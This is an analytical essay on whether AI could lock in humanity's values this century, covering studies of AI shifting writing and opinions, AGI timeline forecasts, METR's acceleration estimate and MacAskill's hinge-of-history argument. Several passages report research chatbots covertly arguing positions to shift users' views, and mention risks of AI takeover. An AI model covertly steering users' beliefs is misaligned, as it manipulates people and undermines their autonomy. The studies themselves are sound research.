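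*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found a shift towards neutrality instead. The researchers asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use AI however they liked. Those who relied on it heavily were nearly 70 percent more likely to write a neutral essay. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let AI write the essay.

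The studies' different tasks help reconcile the two results. Röttger and colleagues gave the AI a person's position to express, and it expressed that position more forcefully. Abdulhai and colleagues let people ask it an open question, and it often gave both sides. In a separate test, Abdulhai and colleagues had three companies' models edit 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. All three models moved the essays in much the same direction, whereas human revisions had moved them in various directions. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar.

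People's writing can become more uniform without their beliefs becoming more uniform. A person can approve a paragraph that overstates their view and still believe what they did before. That paragraph could still affect the loop, because a later model may learn from it as an example of what people think.

Writing with AI can also change the writer's mind. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because people who write with AI evaluate and build on its ideas instead of searching their memories for their own.

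### How far can a conversation move people?

AI can be very persuasive in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that an AI optimised for persuasion would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

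Moral judgments shift too, although the experiments are much smaller. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, and the other from whatever would produce the most wellbeing. Each group moved towards its chatbot's way of thinking. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their attachment to good consequences, and two weeks later by 0.53 and 0.73. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, but it assigned people to the two chatbots at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence of an effect. Some of the effect may be memory, since people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time.

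Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report effects that had not faded after two weeks. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that secretly argued for a different rating. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 at the two-week follow-up. However, the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people repeat a test, which could explain the change. The researchers say that further analysis ruled this explanation out, but a larger study that also pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing.

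In all these experiments, the researchers arranged for people to discuss the topic with an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For one group, it covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open conversation on the topic at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

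The hidden campaign had few chances to work, because the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. Even among people who encountered its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it.

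A tiny effect could still become large if it kept accumulating. Gaining 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks would add up to about 2.2 over ten years, an enormous change. But if only 40 percent of the effect survived from each eight-week period to the next, the total would level off below 0.06. Velez and colleagues surveyed people every week and found no clear sign that the effect was growing. However, they tested a deliberate campaign on one policy for only eight weeks. A feedback loop might work through habits of thought that affect every topic and go unnoticed because nobody intended them.

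The evidence shows short-run similarity in writing, and opinions that shift during a conversation and then partly shift back. It does not show lasting rigidity. The persuasion experiments give some reason to think people remain open to change, since their views can shift by nine points in one conversation. Persuasion would narrow the range of views only if most AI systems kept pushing in the same direction.

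### Who decides which way they push?

Developers now write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. In Anthropic's original method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles, and Anthropic then trained it on the rewritten answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict, and tells models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users.

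In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) that the 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept being shut down.

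These documents could narrow moral views even though they mostly avoid taking sides. More than a billion people use language models every week, and a handful of companies decide how most of those models respond to moral questions. If these companies all ask for balance, people everywhere will get used to similar, balanced answers. In the simulation, a neutral AI still pulled opinion towards the middle, although neutrality had less effect than the other instructions. Anthropic anticipates part of this worry in its constitution, where it asks Claude to help people reason for themselves so that their views don't all become the same.

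On the other hand, the documents are much easier to change than the US Constitution. OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times in 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its constitution after less than three years. People can also choose between rival models, and politics affects their choice. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude.

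If companies train each model on feedback from its own users, such choices could make the models' answers diverge. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90 percent Democratic and the other from one that was 90 percent Republican. The two then gave different answers to 12 to 41 percent of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. In a smaller test, they differed on 32 percent of questions when each model learned only from its own audience, and on 4 percent when both learned from everybody. Real audiences are less lopsided than this, and companies may choose to pool their feedback.

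A variety of models may also slow the loop down. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel (2025) reports that when models trained on their own output for ten rounds, dividing the original data among several models preserved performance better than relying on a few dominant ones. But users could become more rigid even if the models they use vary. Republicans and Democrats who each consulted a sympathetic AI might become harder to persuade, even as the country as a whole stayed diverse. Qiu and colleagues similarly think that assistants that adapt to each user would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

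The differences between companies may also be shallower than their documents suggest. Röttger and colleagues tested Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and never found two of them significantly distorting people's writing in opposite directions. Even when explicitly instructed to preserve the writer's position, the AI still made people seem more extreme. Training a model on a document may work better than adding an instruction to a request, but the result suggests that some shared habits come from how developers build these systems rather than from anything they wrote down. Developers may take much longer to discover an unwritten habit than to revise a constitution, particularly if users like the habit.

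## How much depends on AGI arriving soon?

Someone who expects AGI in 2060 can accept most of MacAskill's argument. For values to become fixed this century, AGI has to arrive early enough for somebody to use it to fix them before 2100, and 2060 would leave forty years. The argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving within the next five years, which is what most forecasters are currently arguing about.

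The date matters much more for what people can do in the meantime. Suppose values become fixed ten years after AGI arrives. If AGI comes in 2030, anyone who wants to change the world's values has until 2040, about fourteen years from now. If it comes in 2060, they have about forty-four years. MacAskill would be right about this century either way, but a movement that needs thirty years to win people over would succeed in time only if AGI came at the later date.

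### When do forecasters expect AGI?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill claimed only that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AGI within fifty years below about 10 percent. His August 2025 essay on path-dependence for Forethought cited much higher figures from Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts. On one definition of AGI, members gave it a 77 percent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. So about six-sevenths of the probability they gave to AGI arriving this century was for arrival by 2045.

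Several well-known researchers now expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who founded the company that became Google DeepMind, has shortened his forecast to two or three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) is an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher at Google DeepMind. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports the longest of these forecasts, which comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events).

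| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% chance before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | About 20% chance before 2029 |
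| Metaculus | August 2025 | AGI, on one definition | 77% chance by 2045 |
| LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person | Median of 2050 |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions of AGI. LEAP's definition sets a high bar for skill but a loose limit on cost. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* requires only AI that matches human workers, but assumes that it costs no more than they do. Lee also discusses the annual State of AI Report, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so it is unclear how anyone could judge the prediction. By the report's own assessment, two of its ten predictions for the previous year were correct, five were partly correct and three were wrong.

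Kokotajlo and Erdil have a more substantial disagreement about whether AI systems could keep improving AI research with a fixed stock of computing power, each improvement making the next one easier. Kokotajlo thinks this will probably happen within a few years of AI taking over the research. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident of it, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

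Recent experience gives some reason to prefer the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate as predictions for the next six to eighteen. Stretching Hassabis's forecast in the same way gives two to nine years, or roughly 2028 to 2035, though a rule that worked for a few months may not work for a few years.

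Opinions are also changing fast, which is a reason not to rely on any single date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. Even if LEAP's median is right, half the century will remain after AGI arrives, so the claim that AGI will probably come this century is much safer than any claim about whether it will come this decade.

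### Is AI research speeding up?

The best outside evidence about the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR measured capabilities with an index that combines many benchmark results. Anthropic's scores on this index have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

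That interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

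If a forecaster thought AGI was ten years away at the old pace of research, a lasting 1.9-fold speedup would cut the wait to a little over five years. A 1.4-fold speedup would cut it to about seven years, and a 1.1-fold speedup to about nine. The wait would be shorter if AI sped up research further over time, and longer if the remaining problems were unlike the well-specified, easily checked tasks METR looked at.

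METR's findings could reasonably change someone's forecast of when AGI will arrive by several years, but they are almost irrelevant to whether anyone would then fix the world's values in place.

### How long after AGI?

To fix values in place, a government that acquired AGI would still need AI systems it could trust and an advantage over its rivals, and it would have to decide which values to keep. MacAskill expects AGI to set off explosive technological development, with society making the relevant inventions in "just years or decades". He thinks it reasonably likely that one dominant power would emerge in the decades after AGI. On his account, values could therefore still be open to change in 2050 even if AGI arrived in 2030.

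The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's effects to be more gradual. His *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right about jobs, government may change slowly too, since armies and courts also have to learn to use new tools. But government could change faster than the economy, because a regime that wants to entrench itself mainly needs to automate its own security forces, while automating an economy requires millions of businesses to change how they work.

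The open period could also end before AGI arrives. If MacAskill is right about lock-in escape velocity, a group could take the decisive step towards permanent control before it had the technology to achieve it, perhaps without anyone recognising the step at the time.

It may be better to think of many important decisions spread over years than of one deadline. A post from the newsletter Multiplier makes this case using rough estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. His views imply about a 50 percent chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. Yet he estimates that decisions made before 2033 account for only about 40 percent of the total importance of decisions about AI, and that decisions made after 2036 account for another 40 percent. Some of the later decisions would be about how to use AI's abilities after people had survived the initial dangers, and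 many of those would presumably depend on people's values.

### Multiplying the chances

The chance of lock-in this century is roughly a product of two probabilities:

chance of lock-in by 2100 = chance of AGI by 2100 × chance of lock-in by 2100 if AGI arrives

This leaves out the chance of lock-in without AGI, which is presumably small. In his book, MacAskill put the result at more than 10 percent. In his 2022 interview with Patel, he said lasting ideological control this century was not very likely but "seriously on the table", at "10% or something".

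If the chance of AGI by 2100 is 90 percent, a 10 percent chance of lock-in implies that lock-in would follow AGI about 11 percent of the time. If the chance of AGI is only 50 percent, it implies 20 percent. So someone who has become more confident about AGI since 2022, but still gives 10 percent for lock-in, has in effect become less worried about what would happen after AGI. The table gives the chance of lock-in for a wider range of assumptions:

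| Chance of AGI by 2100 | If lock-in follows 5% of the time | If it follows 20% of the time | If it follows 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 18% | 45% |
| 99% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Once the chance of AGI reaches 90 percent, raising it further makes little difference. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds about two percentage points in the middle column, while moving from the left column to the right adds about forty. In 2022 a sceptic could reasonably have said that AGI might not come this century, but the stronger objection today is that lock-in is unlikely even with AGI.

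That part of the calculation combines several probabilities that are hard to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70 percent chance that AI could preserve values reliably enough before 2100, a 40 percent chance that somebody would then have the power to enforce them, and a 40 percent chance that whoever had this power would use it to fix moral values in general. Multiplying these gives about 11 percent, and including a 90 percent chance of AGI lowers this to about 10 percent, which happens to match MacAskill's figure. Someone who thought each of the first three was half as likely would get just over 1 percent. A good record of forecasting AI benchmarks is little help in choosing between these estimates, because nothing like AI fixing moral values in place has happened before.

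Earlier AGI also makes lock-in by 2100 more likely because it leaves more time for lock-in to happen. If the chance of lock-in were 0.5 percent in each year after AGI, the chance by 2100 would be about 30 percent with AGI in 2030 and less than 10 percent with AGI in 2080. But this difference is partly due to the choice of 2100 as the cutoff, since lock-in in 2110 would matter just as much as lock-in in 2090.

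MacAskill's 2025 estimate that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century doesn't fit neatly into the formula. A one in three chance of everything being settled by 2100 would produce that fall if nothing changed otherwise, because the variance would fall to zero a third of the time. The same fall would happen if people were certain to settle some things and leave most open. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover, so these other causes would reduce the total variance by at least a sixth. But they include who settles space and which country becomes dominant, so even this part isn't an estimate of value lock-in.

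### Less time to change anyone's mind

If AGI arrives soon, MacAskill's deadline is more believable, but it is also harder to do anything before it. In 2022, Patel asked him how promoting better values could help if a new moral idea takes a century to spread and this century may decide everything.

MacAskill largely accepted the point for people with very short timelines, saying that anyone who thinks "we've got ten years till the end of history" should not try to promote better values broadly. But he thought people should also give substantial probability to history not ending in that sense this century, in which case promoting better values could be very valuable.

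Besides gay rights, his example of fast moral change was effective altruism, the movement he helped found, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. If it grew by something like 30 percent a year, he said, compounding would make it large fairly soon. That figure was a supposition. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and his co-author Mia Taylor put the community's historical growth at 10 to 25 percent a year. The difference matters a great deal over twenty years:

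| Annual growth | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times as large | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 9 times | 87 times |
| 30% | 2.2 times | 14 times | 190 times |

A movement of 10,000 people that grew by 30 percent a year would have about 138,000 members after ten years and 1.9 million after twenty. It would take about 34 years to reach 1 percent of the world's present population, or about 94 years if it grew by 10 percent a year. Few movements keep up such growth for decades, partly because the people who are easiest to persuade tend to join first.

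If AGI is three years away, even a movement growing 30 percent a year would only slightly more than double in size by then. Its members could still have influence by focusing on the few people who decide how to train AI systems and who can give them orders. This might be the only realistic strategy in such a short time, but it is in tension with MacAskill's concern about concentrated power, because a small group would be trying to shape everyone's future by persuading another small group.

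Lock-in can also come too soon for a campaign to affect it. A campaign has a lasting effect only if values become fixed after it succeeds and before its gains fade. Suppose a campaign starting now would take fifteen years to succeed, about as long as it took for support for same-sex marriage to rise from around a quarter of Americans to a majority, and its gains would then last forty years. Lock-in would have to happen between about 2041 and 2081. Someone with short timelines might give lock-in a 15 percent chance before 2041 and a 5 percent chance in the following forty years, while someone with longer timelines might give 3 percent and 10 percent. The first person thinks lock-in is more likely overall, at 20 percent against 13, but has half as much reason to start the campaign.

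AGI might speed up moral change. MacAskill expects "highly persuasive new ideologies" to be among the possible products of an intelligence explosion, so the ten years after AGI could bring more moral upheaval than a century did before. But some causes of moral change, such as younger generations replacing older ones, would be hard to speed up, because children would still take about two decades to grow up and older people would probably live longer. Faster change also wouldn't necessarily give reformers what they want, since a new ideology that spread worldwide in a month might leave people with values they would have rejected if they had been given time to think.

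### Does work achieve more if AGI comes soon?

Many people who work on AI risk argue that their efforts would achieve the most if AGI came soon, because few others would have started working on the problem and the danger would be greater. MacAskill and Taylor dispute this in the Forethought note, which they describe as rough. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they ask how much good a given effort would do if that date were right, leaving aside how likely it is. They call this the effort's leverage.

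They separate two ways of improving the long-run future:

value of preventing AI takeover = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without takeover  
value of improving the trajectory = improvement in the future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

Work on moral values mostly belongs to the second line. Better values do little good if AI takes over, and MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on preventing it and progress will probably be slower when AGI comes. They are unsure whether longer timelines make it easier or harder to improve the trajectory. They therefore tentatively recommend that people doing this work plan for AGI ten or more years away. They think work on preventing takeover has the most leverage if AGI arrives in two to ten years, and that people who can start immediately are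 best placed to focus on the early end of that range.

In an appendix, each of them estimates how good the future would be for each date, assuming no AI takeover. They multiply the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes, of people with good enough values having power, and of people then reflecting and compromising well. By "good enough" they mean values that a good process of reflection would turn into the correct ones.

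| | AI research automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that good enough values have power (Taylor) | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Chance that good enough values have power (MacAskill) | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Overall score (Taylor) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Overall score (MacAskill) | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Both give the middle date the highest score. Taylor thinks a hasty lock-in of "not-quite-right values" is particularly likely if AGI comes very soon. Both score 2045 lower, largely because they think China would be more likely to lead by then, and that a Chinese lead would be more likely to put nearly all power in a few people's hands. This reasoning assumes a lot about politics in both countries two decades from now.

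The date makes surprisingly little difference in these figures. MacAskill's best date scores about 1.6 times as high as his worst, and Taylor's about 1.9 times. (Her four estimates for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would reduce her ratio to about 1.7.) The two co-authors differ far more from each other, even after discussing the question at length. For any given date, Taylor's score is three to five times MacAskill's, mainly because she is much more optimistic that people with good enough values will have power. They call many of the numbers guesses and say they might have ranked the dates differently on a different day.

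The post from Multiplier gives more weight to short timelines. It starts from Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions will happen, then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. Its reasons are that more people will work on the problem later and that it is easier to plan for a world much like today's.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Weight | Share after weighting |
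|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028, which would make them 40 percent more effective each year afterwards. The degree is clearly worth it without the weighting but not with it, because the student would spend the most valuable years in class.

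This result depends mostly on the weights, which the post concedes may be "totally wrong". They come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. Someone who thought work on values had more leverage later could reverse them, giving the years before 2029 a weight of one-third and those after 2036 a weight of three. That would raise the later period's share from 13 percent to 71. The two sides are also partly discussing different kinds of work. An engineer who can make an AI system safer next year has good reason to hurry, while someone founding a moral movement may have to bet on having more time.

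### Could people buy more time?

These comparisons try to predict when AGI will arrive, but people could also change the date. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

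Christiano's reasons concern security and control, but a delay would also give moral argument more time. A movement growing by 30 percent a year would be 30 percent larger after a one-year delay and 3.7 times as large after a five-year one. MacAskill and Taylor point out that waiting would also leave the world exposed for longer to dangers such as engineered pandemics and war between great powers before it had superintelligence to help prevent them. A delay would also help competing moral movements just as much, including any that wanted to fix their own values in place.

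## Does the claim require that we live at the most influential time in history?

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued that some future people will very probably matter at least as much as the people alive now. The opposite seems to follow from his own argument, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), that people may be able to shape the world's values only until AI fixes them. The paper responds to Parfit's remark about the hinge of history, and its final version appeared in a book about Parfit's legacy, also in 2022.

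### What "influential" means

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then, rather than investing it. Investing includes working to increase the number of people who share one's altruistic aims. He chose this definition to help altruists decide whether to spend now or save. Saving looks attractive to anyone who cares mainly about the very long run. At a real return of 5 percent, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and a 200-year delay hardly matters if civilisation lasts for billions of years. Spending now makes sense only if people have much better opportunities now than they will have later.

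A time can be pivotal without being influential in MacAskill's sense. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who has the chance to shape the entire human future but no way of knowing it. This person lives at a pivotal time but has little influence, because they can't turn resources into expected good. MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, explains that influentialness combines how pivotal a moment is with how much people can do about it. Influentialness also varies from person to person. A farmer in the Central African Republic could be living at the most pivotal moment in history but have no access to the opportunities it offers.

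MacAskill knows of two worldviews that would make the present this important. On the "time of perils" view, a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan, people have invented ways to destroy themselves but are not yet wise enough, or spread widely enough through space, to be safe. The danger has to be temporary, because if it stayed high, humanity would probably die out before long and there would be no vast future to protect. On the "value lock-in" view, which he associates mainly with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a new technology will soon let the people or machines in control keep their values in force indefinitely.

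Either view would support what he calls the hinge of history hypothesis, which says that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomically large number of people who will ever live. He suggests reading "among the most influential" as "among the top million". The hypothesis includes the claim that humanity has a vast future.

### The base-rate argument

MacAskill sets a prior, or probability before looking at the evidence, using the self-sampling assumption. Under this assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from everyone who ever lives. For instance, someone in Scotland who knows nothing about their own sense of humour should put their chance of being among Scotland's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

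The number of future people could be enormous. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with only a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people are still to come. Settling a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way would raise that to a trillion trillion. MacAskill shows that the argument works even with a mere hundred trillion:

prior = 1 million / 100 trillion = 1 in 100 million

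Evidence can raise this. How far depends on the Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

final odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, so reaching it from 1 in 100 million takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. (One of his footnotes defines the Bayes factor incorrectly, as the final odds, but his calculation uses it correctly.)

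By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3. It would take fifteen such trials, all independent and positive, to reach 11 million. The case for value lock-in consists of informal arguments about the future, and MacAskill doesn't see how these could be stronger evidence than a good trial, let alone millions of times stronger.

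### Why a low prior is not enough

People are often right to believe very improbable things. If you deal out a shuffled deck of cards, the prior probability of the order you see was about 1 in 10^68, yet you would be right to believe that you saw it. A shuffle is as likely to produce perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, as any other order, but if you saw perfect order, you would be right to suspect that nobody had shuffled the deck. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when, as in this case, some other reasonably plausible hypothesis would explain the evidence much better.

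He thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is fishy because bad reasoning would explain its appeal. Some invented numbers show how strong this point can be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that people's reasoning about such matters is poor, and that poor reasoning leads them to think they live at the hinge of history 1 percent of the time. Suppose also that good reasoning leads them to think so only when it is true. Then:

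poor reasoning: 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000  
good reasoning: 0.9 × 1 in 100 million = about 1 in 110 million

Someone who finds themselves believing the hypothesis should then think it about 110,000 times likelier that they have reasoned badly.

MacAskill gives two reasons to expect bad reasoning about whether we live at the most influential time. Current events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to exaggerate the danger. His example of the first is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin conquered them, ending the Hundred Schools period, but the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later.

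In the 2019 post, MacAskill estimated the strength of the evidence more directly. He supposed that at least one of the past hundred centuries would have seemed like the hinge of history to thoughtful people living in it. If such evidence turns up in 1 percent of ordinary centuries, its Bayes factor is at most 100. A factor of 100 would raise his prior for a century there from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he said it felt "very made-up and very unstable".

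### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's second argument doesn't need a prior. He asks what an educated European in 1600 could have done for the distant future. Such a person typically believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and had no idea how long humanity might last. They would have done more good by passing their money on to people today. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1970, who had not heard of nuclear winter and could have done little about dangerous AI.

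If knowledge keeps growing, people today stand in the same position relative to their descendants. Suppose you have a 60 percent chance of making the right decision about some money and a later person has an 80 percent chance. It is better to pass the money on, as long as doing so loses less than a fifth of the value of a right decision. MacAskill accepts that learning will eventually slow down and that waiting will then no longer be worthwhile.

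Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied in the comments on the 2019 post that a person who helps found a field such as AI safety or population ethics achieves far more than one who joins it later and makes it 1 percent larger. The best opportunities may therefore run out even as knowledge improves. He also pointed out that Turing and other pioneers discussed the dangers of AI from the beginning, so anyone who had searched for threats to humanity in 1950 could have found this one.

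MacAskill also assumes that knowledge and opportunities will keep growing as they have in the past. If values were locked in, knowledge might still grow enormously, but the opportunity to change the world's values would be gone. His argument from growing knowledge therefore isn't independent evidence against lock-in, because he has already assumed that lock-in won't happen soon.

### What MacAskill grants to the other side

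MacAskill thinks two facts about the present should raise the probability of the hypothesis a good deal. One is that everyone lives on a single planet. This means a single disaster could kill everyone, each person controls an unusually large share of civilisation's resources, and anyone can communicate with almost anyone else. But he adds that people may stay mostly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, in which case this century isn't special in this respect. A second planet also wouldn't give much protection against a hostile superintelligence, which he says experts on these risks consider the most likely cause of extinction.

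The other fact is that the world economy is growing unusually fast, which MacAskill considers the best argument for the hypothesis. Even 2 percent annual growth can't continue for 10,000 years, because the economy would then be 10^19 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. When growth is fast, people are inventing things quickly, so they are more likely to come across a technology that decides the future. He says that anyone who sees even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should see at least the same chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years or so.

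That concession weakens his comparison with randomised trials. If civilisation lasts a million centuries, the prior that any given century is the most influential is one in a million. Spreading a 10 percent probability evenly over a hundred centuries gives each of them 1 in 1,000. One uncontroversial fact about economic growth has then raised the probability a thousandfold, so informal arguments can raise a very low prior by a large factor. This argument still doesn't distinguish the present century from the other ninety-nine, and MacAskill notes that rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

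### Mogensen: survival should not be part of the definition

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy. If we knew that this version was true, we would have no reason to work on preventing extinction this century, because we would know it wasn't going to happen.

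Mogensen suggests saying instead that the expected number of future people is vast, which allows for a real chance of early extinction. This changes the calculation. If N is the number of future people in millions, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all the possible futures. It is not 1 divided by the average of N. The two can differ enormously, because short futures dominate the first and long futures dominate the second. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes:

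0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

The prior is then at least 1,300 times higher than MacAskill's 1 in 100 million, and a Bayes factor of about 8,600 would be enough to raise it to 10 percent.

Mogensen's correction is sound, but it doesn't help the value lock-in view very much. Nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon. If a hundred trillion people are yet to come, the prior of being among the million most influential people is 1 in 100 million, as before, and lock-in matters most in those long futures. MacAskill also defends the original version. Most people who believe in a time of perils think humanity has a decent chance of getting through it, so they must give a decent probability to the claim he attacks, that the future will be vast and people alive now will have been among the most influential ever.

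Mogensen's objection to the argument from growing knowledge is stronger. The argument assumes that people today are more influential than anyone before them. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so by MacAskill's own method that assumption should also start with a very low probability.

He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear, which matters for efforts to change values. MacAskill counts recruiting more impartial altruists as investment. Yet he says a person in 1600 lacked good opportunities to help the long run directly, with the possible exception of shaping the values of the time. Persuading people to abolish torture would apparently be spending, while persuading them to become altruists would be investing. If most work on values is investing, the low prior is no objection to it. In fact, the 2019 post suggests that movement-building and research in moral philosophy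 look more promising if the present is not the hinge of history.

### Ord's alternative prior

In a comment on the 2019 post, Toby Ord argued that a uniform prior is wrong for events such as extinction or permanent lock-in, because each can happen only once. If such an event has the same chance of happening in each century until it happens, it is more likely to happen in an early century than in a late one.

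Ord suggested starting from a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something could have happened in each of n periods but hasn't, the chance that it happens in the next is:

1 / (n + 2)

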